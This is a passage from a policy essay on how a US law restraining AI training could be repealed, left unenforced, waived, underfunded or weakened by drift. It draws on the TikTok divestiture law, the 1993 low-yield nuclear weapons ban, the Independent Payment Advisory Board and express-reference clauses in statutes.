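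In 1965 the House voted to repeal section 14(b), but a filibuster stopped the bill in the Senate, even though Democrats held 68 seats there. Employers and many southern Democrats wanted to keep the section, and Senate rules allowed them to win without a majority. They might have lost without the filibuster, but it worked only because their allies in the Senate cared enough to keep talking.

### The ban on developing small nuclear weapons

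After the Gulf War of 1991, analysts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory proposed nuclear weapons much smaller than those in the American arsenal. Critics feared that a president would be more willing to use such weapons. In 1993 Congress banned research that could lead to them, and ten years later it repealed the ban.

Two House Democrats, John Spratt of South Carolina and Elizabeth Furse of Oregon, put the ban into the annual defense authorization act. It barred the Energy Department, which designs American nuclear weapons, from research and development that could lead to the production of a new weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third that of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban had exceptions, including one for work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons.

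George W. Bush's administration asked Congress to repeal the ban in 2003. Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear weapons agency, argued that it discouraged research because scientists could not know in advance whether an idea might lead to a forbidden weapon. Officials said they wanted freedom to do research and had no plans to build anything. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the Senate's defense bill included the repeal.

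Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy led the defense of the ban, with support from arms control groups. In May 2003 they tried to remove the repeal from the bill and lost 51 to 43. The House preferred to allow research but keep the ban on development. The final bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004, repealed the whole ban. It also required the Energy Department to get specific approval from Congress before it started engineering any such weapon.

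Forty-three senators voted to keep the ban, two more than they needed to sustain a filibuster. But the repeal was one section of a bill that authorized the nation's defense programs during the Iraq war, and to block it they would have had to block the whole bill. Only three senators voted against the final bill. Counting only the votes on the ban would have overstated how safe it was.

The supporters' view explains this better. No company, state or profession lost income when the ban ended, and the weapons laboratories gained new work. The ban's defenders were legislators and advocacy groups who believed in it, but few of the legislators would hold up a defense bill to keep it. The timing also matches Ragusa's results, since the repeal came ten years after passage, when the other party controlled Congress and the presidency.

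The repeal did not lead quickly to new weapons. In 2004 David Hobson, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on energy spending, led a successful effort to deny money for research on new warhead designs. The United States did not deploy a new low-yield warhead until about the end of 2019, after Congress had authorized a modified submarine warhead in 2018. For several years Hobson, through his control of a budget, restrained the laboratories more than the 43 senators had.

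### Who would defend an AI restraint

Patashnik and Kent Weaver, a political scientist at Georgetown University, think policymakers can often foresee when a law will be hard to sustain. One warning sign is that the law spreads its benefits thinly across the public while imposing large short-term losses on particular groups. A law restraining AI would fit this description closely.

Suppose a restraint cost each of ten developers $5 billion a year, and the reduction in risk was worth $300 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $102 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion. But every company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would campaign over $300. Chipmakers, investors and towns that expected tax revenue from data centers might join the developers.

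The benefits of an AI restraint would also be hard to see. Patashnik makes this point about public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, which may do a great deal of good but win few committed supporters. If an AI restraint prevented a disaster, voters would see only that none had happened, and some would conclude that the restraint had never been necessary.

Support for a restraint would depend on its design. A ban would create few jobs or businesses that depended on it. It might still weaken the opposition, as airline deregulation did, if developers broke up their research teams and invested in products that the law allowed. But companies that kept earning large profits from existing models could afford to lobby for repeal, like the industries that won back their tax breaks after 1986.

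A short pause would probably do worse, since companies could wait it out and few people would build careers or businesses around a rule due to end in three years. Sunset clauses suit policies with strong constituencies. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 had expiry dates, but so many people benefited from them that Congress extended them and in 2013 made most permanent. Patashnik advises giving programs with weaker constituencies as long a life as possible, ideally at least ten years.

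Licensing would give the law more defenders. Laboratories would sell tests, auditors would inspect developers, and lawyers would prepare applications. Patashnik and Zelizer note that when laws with diffuse benefits last, it is often because businesses that provide services under them want to protect their income. A developer that had spent heavily on a license might also oppose repeal because it would let cheaper rivals into the market. This could divide the industry, with established companies defending licensing and newer ones opposing it.

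Such defenders might not want the law to be strict. New York limited the number of taxis in 1937, and the owners of taxi permits defended the limit for decades because scarcity made the permits valuable, though the limit did not always serve passengers. By 2014 some permits had sold for more than $1 million. A licensed AI developer might likewise fight to keep the licensing system while lobbying for easier tests, and auditors would still get paid if the tests became easier. The law could survive with plenty of support but do little to limit dangerous models.

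Labor unions and professional associations could be more independent allies. They already have members and staff across the country, and many of their members fear losing work to AI. But a limit on new training runs would not stop employers from replacing people with existing models, so a union might prefer to use its influence to seek rules about layoffs.

Congress could try to attract more defenders by requiring extra audits or by making licenses scarce and valuable. This would raise the same problem as the choice between a carbon tax and tradable permits. Some requirements would make the law more expensive without making AI safer, and a scarce license might keep out a small company with better safety practices than existing license holders.

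## The view that a statute can stay on the books and stop binding

Congress has never repealed the law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose its American users. Large majorities of both parties voted for it, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. But American companies openly provided the services it banned for most of its first year in force, because President Trump had ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it.

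Skeptics think it is a mistake to focus on whether a law will survive repeal, because a law can stop binding while it is still on the books. Forty-one senators can block a repeal bill, and a strong lobby can deter members from voting for one, but neither can make an attorney general bring a case. A president who disliked an AI restraint could tell prosecutors to leave developers alone without going through Congress. A law can also lose its effect if the technology changes and Congress can't agree on an amendment. Studies that count repeals would still classify such a law as surviving.

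### How the TikTok law passed

The House first passed the TikTok bill on March 13, 2024, by 352 to 65, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. It stalled in the Senate, where some members thought its six-month deadline was too short for such a large sale. House Republicans then attached a version with a longer deadline to a $95 billion foreign aid package. Hadero (2024), in *TikTok parent edges closer to being forced to sell*, reports that this helped speed the bill through Congress. The House passed the part of the package containing the TikTok bill by 360 to 58 on April 20 (Fortune, 2024). The Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18 three days later, and President Biden signed it the next day.

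Both April votes were well above the two thirds needed to override a veto, and a law restraining AI is unlikely to start with more support.

*Public Law 118-50* (2024) made it illegal for app stores and internet hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States while ByteDance controlled it. The ban took effect 270 days after enactment, on January 19, 2025, and would end if ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture." A company that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 for each user who accessed the app as a result. With 170 million American users, the maximum came to about $850 billion.

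The president could postpone the ban once, by up to 90 days. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that ByteDance had a path to a sale, that there was evidence of significant progress, and that binding agreements were in place.

TikTok argued that the law violated its right to free speech. On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*.

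### Five orders and a set of letters

When the ban took effect, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai cut off service. Trump, who would take office the next day, urged the companies to restore access and promised an executive order. Oracle and Akamai restored service within hours, while Apple and Google waited.

Biden had said he would leave enforcement to his successor. Neither president used the 90-day extension, as a letter from Senator Markey's office pointed out. To use it, Brookings explains, Trump would have had to certify progress toward a sale, and no sale was under way. Instead, he signed an order on January 20 telling the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, and later signed four more.

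| Date of order | End of the non-enforcement period |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

Apple and Google restored TikTok on February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them that the administration would not prosecute, according to OPB's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025). Bondi's April letters, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), told each recipient that it had "committed no violation" and owed nothing. The department also told Apple and Google that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period. Its letters to Amazon, Microsoft and Akamai on the same day did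 not include that promise.

Bondi argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's responsibility for national security and foreign affairs, and that the law should be read not to infringe on those powers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answers that the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations. The president has a few exclusive powers in foreign affairs, such as deciding which borders the United States recognizes, but the Supreme Court has defined them narrowly. Courts may stretch the meaning of an ambiguous statute to avoid a constitutional problem, but this law stated exactly when the president could delay it.

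Rozenshtein has the stronger argument. But a future president could easily make the same claim about a law restraining AI, since officials often describe AI as a contest with China.

### The sale

The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025), signed on September 25, declared that a planned sale would meet the law's requirements once the parties carried it out. The deal closed in January 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together own 45 percent of the new American company. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third.

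ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. The new company also licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. The law requires a sale to rule out any continuing operational relationship, including "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm." The license seems to conflict with that requirement, but the law let the president decide whether a sale qualified.

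The law did have some effect. ByteDance gave up majority ownership of its American business, which it probably would not have done without the threat of a ban. But Trump chose the timing and approved terms that Congress might have rejected. An AI law could end up the same way, with a president using the threat of enforcement to extract concessions that have little to do with safety.

A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal government devices. Congress had not changed that law either, but in July 2026 government lawyers concluded that officials could use the app again because ByteDance no longer owned it, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

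### Why courts rarely order enforcement

The Constitution says the president "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that this duty "implies a power to forbid their execution." Congress had ordered the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to credit mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury official found they were owed. Kendall credited only part of that sum, and the Court required him to credit the rest.

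Kendall owed a definite sum to particular people, but prosecutors and regulators usually have to choose among many possible cases. Courts are much less willing to make those choices for them.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs the agency had not approved for that use, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, because an agency with limited staff must set priorities and does not usually coerce anyone by declining to act. Congress can overcome the presumption by telling the agency when it must act. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its legal duties.

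The TikTok case arguably fits both exceptions. Under the law, the attorney general "shall conduct investigations" and, if an investigation finds a violation, "shall pursue enforcement". The president's orders also covered every violation, so he was not just prioritizing the most serious cases.

But a court can consider these points only if someone has standing, the right to bring the case. That normally requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged the Biden administration's priorities for immigration arrests. Federal statutes said officers "shall" arrest certain people, and the states said they incurred costs when officers did not. The Court ruled eight to one that the states lacked standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on an older principle that one person generally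 has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes another. He suggested that states might have standing if Congress had authorized such suits or if the executive had wholly abandoned enforcement.

Suppose a president told prosecutors to ignore a ban on large training runs, and a safety group sued. Even if its members sincerely feared a disaster, a court would probably call that injury too speculative to give the group standing. The group would have standing after a disaster, but by then the lawsuit could not prevent it.

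TikTok's users wanted the app, so they had no reason to demand enforcement. The main challenge came only in March 2026, after the sale closed. Two software engineers who owned shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta asked the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the investigations the law required. A former ByteDance employee who blamed the sale for their job loss joined them in April.

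The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company and that these shareholders had sued too late. The law allows 90 days to challenge an official action, and the government said the last such action was the order of September 25, 2025. By that reasoning, the deadline passed on December 24, about four weeks before the sale closed. The court had not ruled on these arguments and the case was still pending in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

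Congress could have responded by cutting the Justice Department's budget or refusing to confirm its nominees, but it did neither. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* quotes a senior Republican senator whose strongest complaint was "I'm not overly delighted." Some Democrats disliked the ban and offered to pass a longer extension, but the administration showed no interest. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue when the executive branch does not enforce a law they voted for.

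Most of the 79 senators who voted for the law no longer cared enough to fight for it. That fits the view that laws depend on their supporters, although more committed supporters would still have needed a way to make the executive act.

### Waivers and exemptions

If a law contains a broad exception, a president can use it instead of defying the law. Congress often includes such exceptions in laws on foreign affairs. Public Law 118-50, for example, requires sanctions on foreign fentanyl traffickers but lets the president waive them after finding that a waiver serves the national security interest.

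In 1995 Congress voted by large majorities to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem by 1999. The act allowed the president to suspend its main penalty for six months at a time on national security grounds. Presidents of both parties did so for almost two decades, and the embassy did not open in Jerusalem until 2018.

Exemptions can work in a similar way. The Corporate Transparency Act required millions of small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. Congress enacted it over Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill. In March 2025, Trump's Treasury Department used a power in the law to exempt every company formed in the United States. A law can survive a veto and still lose most of its force when the same president returns to office. If Congress enacted an AI restraint over Trump's veto in 2027 and gave an agency a general power to make exemptions, he could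 do much the same to it.

The strict conditions on the TikTok law's narrow exception did not stop Trump from promising not to enforce the law, but they left the companies without a safe legal basis for their conduct. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, thinks that even a fraudulent certification would probably have protected them better than the promise alone.

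An AI law would likely need some exception for emergencies or military work. If the exception covered only named government projects and expired after 90 days, a president would find it harder to use it to exempt the whole industry from the law.

### Withheld money and empty posts

Licensing depends on inspectors and technical staff, so a president could weaken it by withholding their budget. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is supposed to prevent this. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend money on programs he disliked. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may hold the money for up to 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release it.

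In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request. Much of the aid would expire on September 30, before the 45 days were up, so he could prevent the spending even if Congress did nothing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considers this tactic illegal. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the administration had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 act barred the groups' suit. The act lets the head of the GAO sue, but that happened only once in the act's first fifty years.

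A separate dispute concerned a broad pause on federal grants and loans. The federal appeals court in Washington vacated an order blocking the pause because the White House budget office had withdrawn the underlying memorandum, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. Neither ruling settled whether a president may refuse to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Even a temporary hold on funds could cause an agency that licenses AI to lose staff whom developers would gladly hire.

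A president can also leave an agency without leaders. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases with only two of its five seats filled, which cast doubt on nearly 600 decisions. In January 2025 Trump fired a board member, and the board lacked enough members to act for most of that year.

An AI law's default rule determines what happens when the agency enforcing it has no staff. If developers may start training unless the agency objects within 60 days, they get automatic approval. If they must have a license first, nobody can train legally. Developers would then have a reason to want the agency staffed, unless the president also promised not to prosecute them.

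### Policy drift

The minimum wage is an example of policy drift, in which a law loses effect even though nobody changes its text. Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, used this idea in a 2004 article to explain what had happened to American social programs. Congress had made few outright cuts, but jobs had become less secure and many workers had lost employer health coverage, so the programs left people exposed to more of the risks they now faced. Hacker argued that this was often a political choice, because opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a program could still block efforts to update it.

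An AI law with a fixed threshold would be especially vulnerable. Suppose Congress required a license for any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that Biden's revoked AI order used for reporting, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous ability took 10²⁶ calculations when the law passed, a developer could produce an equally dangerous model without a license using a ninth of that computing after two years, or about an eightieth after four.

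The 41 senators needed to block a lower threshold could say that it was too low. They would never have to vote for repeal or tell voters that they opposed regulating AI.

The threshold could also become too strict for some models. As chips became cheaper, more companies might train large but harmless models that required a license. Those companies would lobby against the law, even as dangerous small models escaped it.

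Congress could let an agency adjust the threshold, but that would give a hostile president another way to weaken the law. It could instead write the changes into the statute, much as it made Social Security benefits rise automatically with prices. For example, the threshold might fall by two thirds each year unless Congress voted otherwise. This would better protect the law from gridlock and the president, but it relies on a forecast of progress in algorithms. If that progress slowed, the law would soon cover thousands of ordinary models.

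### Writing a law for a president who dislikes it

Supporters of an AI restraint can fairly reply that the TikTok law was unusually easy to leave unenforced, because only the attorney general could enforce it. Bondi relied on this in her letters, promising that the Justice Department would intervene in lawsuits to defend her "exclusive authority to enforce the Act." A law that let others sue companies directly would pose a different problem for a president.

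Congress has often given private citizens that right. The Endangered Species Act, for example, let opponents of a nearly finished federal dam in Tennessee sue to protect a small fish, the snail darter. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the dam, even though the government wanted to finish it. Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year, but the lawsuit had forced it to make that decision openly.

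An AI law could allow a licensed developer to sue an unlicensed competitor. Congress cannot give standing to people who have suffered no concrete harm, but a company that obeyed the law and lost customers to one that broke it would have a good claim to standing. The TikTok challengers' weak position supports this remedy. The law gave them no right to sue Apple, Google or Oracle, so they had to argue mainly from the value of their shares.

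Congress could also authorize state attorneys general to enforce the law, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. A state would sue the company directly, so it would not need a court to direct federal prosecutors, as Texas and Louisiana tried to get one to do. State officials answer to different voters and might act when the federal government did not. A hostile administration would probably argue that the Constitution reserves enforcement of federal law to the president, or try to take over the cases. The TikTok law had no such clause, so it provides little evidence about whether state enforcement would work.

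The TikTok law shows that mandatory language is weak on its own. The attorney general had a duty to investigate, but the department took no public action to do so, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026). The drafting did not help, because the law said the attorney general "shall" pursue enforcement but "may" bring a lawsuit, and left unclear how else she could enforce it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok* (2024) pointed out.

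Legal duties are easier to enforce when Congress makes them specific and someone has standing to sue. By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide within a few years whether to license a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Under President Obama, who opposed the site, the commission stopped work on the application. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered it to resume. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that a president may not ignore a legal command because of a policy disagreement. But the commission had only about $11 million left for the work, and Congress provided no more. The commission finished its safety review but never decided whether to grant the license.

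A duty to decide an AI license application within 90 days could help a developer whom the agency had ignored. It would do less to stop the agency from approving a dangerous application, since the agency could meet the deadline by approving everything.

Court orders can also outlast an administration's interest in a case. In 2019 TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, settled a federal case over data on children under 13, and the settlement became a court order. The Justice Department later asked to end the order, but the judge refused to do so on the department's request alone, as Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports. An administration that enforced an AI law could obtain similar orders against developers, and its successor would need a judge's agreement to lift them. Such orders would not help in the law's first years if the president opposed it from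 the beginning.

Limitation periods, the time the government has to sue, can expose companies to lawsuits under a later president. Rozenshtein puts the period for TikTok violations at five years. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, and would have about a year to sue over the earliest violations and two years to sue over the latest. Congress could easily have allowed longer. Elsewhere in Public Law 118-50, it extended the period for violations of economic sanctions from five years to ten. With a ten-year period, TikTok's partners would have remained at risk until early 2036.

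The companies might argue that they relied on the government's promises. Courts sometimes accept this defense when an official has told someone that an act is legal, but rarely when the official has only promised not to prosecute. Bondi's letters did both. Even before she sent them, Rozenshtein thought a court would probably find the companies' reliance unreasonable, because they had expert lawyers and had shown that they understood the law by cutting off TikTok when it took effect. He also doubts that Bondi's promise to relinquish the claims would bind a later administration.

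Criminal penalties would give executives a more personal reason to obey, but a president could pardon them, and a later president could not undo the pardon. A pardon would not cancel damages that a company owed to a competitor, so private damages are a more durable deterrent than the threat of prison.

All of these remedies depend partly on how cautious companies are, and the TikTok case is discouraging. Apple and Google stayed out for only 25 days while they waited for a letter, despite enormous potential penalties. Oracle and Akamai took a greater risk by returning before Trump took office. Executive Functions suggests that the companies expected the next administration to have higher priorities than punishing them for supporting a popular app, and that they may also have feared retaliation if they refused the president's offer.

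An AI developer might make the same calculation. It would need a cloud provider, a chip supplier and investors to go along with an illegal training run, and any of them could refuse. But TikTok needed several large companies too, and none of the major ones withheld their services for long.

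## Whether drafting can make a law hard to repeal

Congress can draft an AI law that lets states and private companies enforce it when the president will not. Protecting the law from a later Congress is harder, but drafters have tried. The table shows how the main provisions they have used might be worded in an act banning large training runs.

| Device | Possible wording in an AI act |
|---|---|
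| Flat ban on repeal | No later Congress may repeal this act. |
| Supermajority for repeal | Congress may repeal this act only by a three-fifths vote in each chamber. |
| Express-reference clause | No later law limits this act unless it cites this act by name. |
| Condition for lifting the ban | The ban continues until Congress has enacted a licensing system. |
| Special procedure | Neither chamber may consider a repeal bill until a scientific panel has reported. |

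Under the orthodox rule, a flat ban on repeal or a supermajority requirement has no legal force against a later statute. The other, more modest devices can each have some effect. In the 2010 health-care law, Congress combined several of them in what is probably its most elaborate attempt to protect part of a statute from later Congresses.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

The Affordable Care Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow the growth of Medicare spending. The president was to appoint its 15 voting members with the Senate's consent. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per person would grow faster than a set target, the Board had to propose savings. The health secretary would then carry out the proposal unless Congress stepped in by August 15. The Board could not raise premiums or restrict benefits, so most of the savings would have come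 from lower payments to doctors, drug plans and other providers.

Supporters of such a board hoped that appointed experts with long terms could make cuts that elected members, under pressure from lobbyists, would not. Those lobbyists could also press Congress to abolish the Board, so the act's drafters tried to make that difficult. The text, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2011), set out one special route for ending the process:

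- A member of Congress had to introduce a joint resolution, which becomes law in the same way as a bill, in 2017 and no later than February 1.
- The resolution had to have a prescribed title, a single prescribed sentence and no preamble.
- Three fifths of all the members of each chamber had to vote for it.
- It had to become law by August 15, 2017. The Board would then have closed a year later.

Another provision barred both chambers from considering any bill that would change the special procedures for the Board's proposals. Like the R* clause in the example of bicycles in the park, it also barred them from considering changes to the provision itself. The Senate could waive the bar only with 60 votes.

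Opponents read this as a ban on repeal. Blackman (2015), in *Congress Should Repeal the IPAB, Even Though Obamacare Says It Can't*, complained that the law forbade Congress to abolish the Board except during about a month in 2017. Three House Republicans had already sued, arguing that the clause took away their constitutional power to legislate and discouraged them from speaking freely as legislators (ACA Litigation Blog, 2010). A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2014 because nobody could yet know whether the Board would ever cut anyone's payments, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

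The text was narrower than its opponents claimed. It defined one kind of resolution and gave it a fast track in the Senate, with no filibuster and at most ten hours of debate. It did not expressly forbid Congress to abolish the Board by an ordinary bill. Even the House Committee on Ways and Means, in a report favoring repeal, *Medicare Decisions Accountability Act of 2011* (2012), took the view that repeal bills in other years would merely lack the fast track.

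The opponents had a better argument based on the word "and." For savings due in 2020 or later, the act let Congress block a proposal if it passed a law superseding that proposal "and" had enacted the special resolution in 2017. Read literally, this meant that if Congress missed the 2017 deadline, it could never again block the Board's proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), however, treats the two steps as alternatives. Even if Congress had missed the deadline, a court would have had to follow a later law that clearly canceled a proposal.

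### How Congress abolished it

The clause had a small effect on the first repeal bills. A 2012 bill from the House Committee on Ways and Means would have abolished the Board but kept Congress's special procedures for handling the Board's proposals, because repealing those too would have exposed the bill to a point of order, an objection that a bill breaks the chamber's rules.

The House dealt with the problem more directly in January 2013, when it adopted rules that included a sentence providing that the Board's special procedures would not apply in that Congress. It did the same in 2015 and 2017.

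Members of both parties tried the special route when it opened. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, introduced a resolution with the required wording, and Republicans introduced two more. One of those two had 25 Republican sponsors and reached the Senate on February 1, the last permitted day, but died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SJR17* (2017). Congress had enacted none of the three resolutions by August 15.

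On November 2 the House took up an ordinary repeal bill. It first adopted a resolution, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 849* (2017), that waived all points of order against considering the bill. It then passed the bill 307 to 111, with dozens of Democrats in favor. Apart from its title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Seniors Access to Medicare Act* (2017) was one sentence that repealed the sections creating the Board and restored the earlier law.

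The repeal finally became law as part of a large budget deal, which the Senate passed by 71 to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The House vote was about 20 short of three fifths of its members, and the special route had been closed for months, but neither prevented the repeal. Axios' *Congress keeps undoing its own efforts to control health care costs* (2018) described the repeal as the latest of several bipartisan retreats from attempts to limit health spending. The Social Security Administration's *Independent Medicare Advisory Board*, the official note on the deleted section, records the repeal as effective on February 9, 2018.

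The Board's provisions stayed in the law for almost eight years, but the clause probably did little to keep them there. President Obama, who had signed the act, could veto a repeal until January 2017, and Democrats controlled the Senate until 2015. Repeal also carried a budget cost, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated in October 2017 at $17.5 billion in additional expected Medicare spending between 2022 and 2027.

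The Board was also unusually easy to abolish. Spending growth never exceeded the target, so the Board never had work to do, and no president nominated a member. It therefore lacked the defenders that a working licensing agency would have. The clause restricting repeal may even have hurt the Board by giving opponents a constitutional objection in addition to those about health care. An AI law with a similar clause would invite the same objection.

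### Why each chamber can drop a statutory procedure

The House could disable part of a statute without the Senate or the president because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules of procedure. When Congress writes a procedure for itself into a statute, each chamber treats it as one of its own rules and may change it like any other. Congress accepted this in the 2010 act, writing that it was enacting the special procedures "with full recognition of the constitutional right of either House to change the rules."

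The House can also set a procedure aside for a single bill. It usually debates major bills under a special rule, a resolution from its Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate and often waives every point of order. In *The Independent Payment Advisory Board*, an April 2013 report, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that such a waiver would leave members unable to enforce the limits protecting the Board. The House used this method in 2017.

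Statutory procedures last longer in the Senate than in the House. Because senators' terms are staggered, the Senate regards itself as a continuing body whose rules carry over from one Congress to the next. Changing or suspending those rules in the regular way takes unanimous consent or a large majority. Federal budget law contains several limits that the Senate can waive only with 60 votes, and senators have kept them for decades, partly because each party expects to need them when it is in the minority. These limits are the best evidence that a statutory procedure can constrain later legislators, but they last because senators choose to keep them.

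A rule requiring 60 senators to agree before the Senate can consider repealing an AI restraint would add little as long as an ordinary repeal bill already needs 60 votes for cloture. It would matter more for a repeal bill that opponents could not filibuster. The rule would also have to be simple enough for the Senate's presiding officer to apply. The limits protecting the Board's proposals depended on whether an alternative saved as much money, which an actuary could estimate. A rule against raising a computing threshold before a panel had reported would be much easier to apply than a rule against any bill that "weakens AI safety", which would leave the presiding officer to settle a scientific dispute.

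If a chamber ignored such a rule, the resulting law would almost certainly still be valid. Courts treat a bill as properly passed once the presiding officers of both chambers have signed it, and they do not check whether members followed every internal rule. A special procedure could give supporters of the AI law, at most, some delay and a public vote to set the procedure aside.

### A two-thirds rule in Britain

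The British Parliament got around a supermajority requirement in a similar way in 2019. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set general elections at five-year intervals. An early election required either a successful vote of no confidence in the government or a motion supported by at least two thirds of all members of the House of Commons (434 of 650).

Prime Minister Theresa May easily reached that number in 2017. Boris Johnson, who led a minority government in 2019, asked for an early election three times and failed each time. On October 28 he won the vote 299 to 70 but was 135 votes short of the threshold.

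The next day his government introduced a short bill setting an election for December 12, despite the 2011 act. An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority, and this one passed the Commons by 438 to 20 the same day. It became law on October 31, and the election took place on schedule. Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

The two-thirds rule applied to a motion, not to new legislation, so using a bill did not break it. The rule still caused Johnson some difficulty, because a bill had to go through the House of Lords and members could try to amend it, as some did by proposing a different election date. The large final majority came only after the main opposition party changed its mind about holding an election. The rule therefore mattered while a determined minority government lacked reliable support, but it gave no protection once a majority was willing to legislate.

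An AI act might have the same gap. If it let Congress suspend a ban by a two-thirds resolution, a later majority could ignore that procedure and pass an ordinary bill suspending the ban.

### Requiring a later law to name the earlier one

An express-reference clause is much easier to satisfy than a supermajority rule, because the later Congress needs no extra votes and only has to add a few words to its bill. *Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"*, on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, found about ten examples of one common wording in federal law, and other statutes phrase the requirement differently. For instance, a section of patent law takes precedence over any future act that does not specifically cite it and provide otherwise.

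The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a clause in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955). The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set standards for fair hearings and provided that later laws could change them only in express terms. In 1952 Congress departed from those standards by assigning deportation hearings to officers whose superiors also supervised investigations. Carlos Marcello, whom the government was trying to deport, argued that the 1946 standards still applied because the 1952 law did not mention them.

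The Court ruled against him. The text of the 1952 law and the debates in Congress showed clearly that Congress meant the new procedure to replace the old one, and the Court did not require Congress to use particular words. An early draft had contained the express reference, but Congress dropped it without explanation.

In *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), the government was withholding a man's Social Security benefits to collect old student loans. The Social Security Act protects benefits from creditors and requires any law that limits this protection to refer to it expressly. The Court found that a later debt-collection law did so. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed but wrote separately that the reference was unnecessary. He argued that when two laws plainly conflict, the later one governs, whether or not it contains the "magical password" the earlier one requires.

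In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) a majority of the Court took much the same view of Congress's power. Under an 1871 law, when Congress changes the penalty for a crime, the old penalty still applies to crimes already committed unless the new act expressly provides otherwise. In 2010 Congress reduced the penalties for crack cocaine without mentioning people who had committed their crimes earlier but had not yet been sentenced. The Court gave them the lighter penalties by five votes to four, because it inferred from the act and its background that Congress had wanted this. Scalia, dissenting, still thought Congress could override the 1871 law by implication, but he did not find the implication clear enough.

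Express-reference clauses still have some influence after these cases. In *Dorsey* the Court treated the 1871 law as a background principle, so the later act had to show a clear intention to depart from it. A 2020 dispute over gun records shows how much this requirement can matter.

Starting in 2003, Congress regularly attached to spending bills a provision barring the federal firearms agency from using its money to release gun-tracing data. In 2009 Congress changed the Freedom of Information Act so that a new law could exempt records from disclosure only if it cited the relevant section. The 2010 and 2012 provisions did not cite it. When the Center for Investigative Reporting asked for some of the data, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that those provisions did not exempt the data from disclosure.

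Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He thought the citation requirement was void because the Constitution already sets out how a bill becomes law and one Congress cannot add steps for later ones. The majority saw no need to decide this. It asked whether the spending provisions and the 2009 law truly conflicted, and relied on the courts' strong reluctance to find that a provision in a spending bill has implicitly repealed another law.

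Later that month the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reached the opposite result on the same provisions. It reasoned that the restriction was older than the citation requirement, that Congress had begun re-enacting it only two months after the requirement became law, and that Congress clearly meant it to stay in effect. But the court added that the citation requirement could still guide how courts read more ambiguous statutes.

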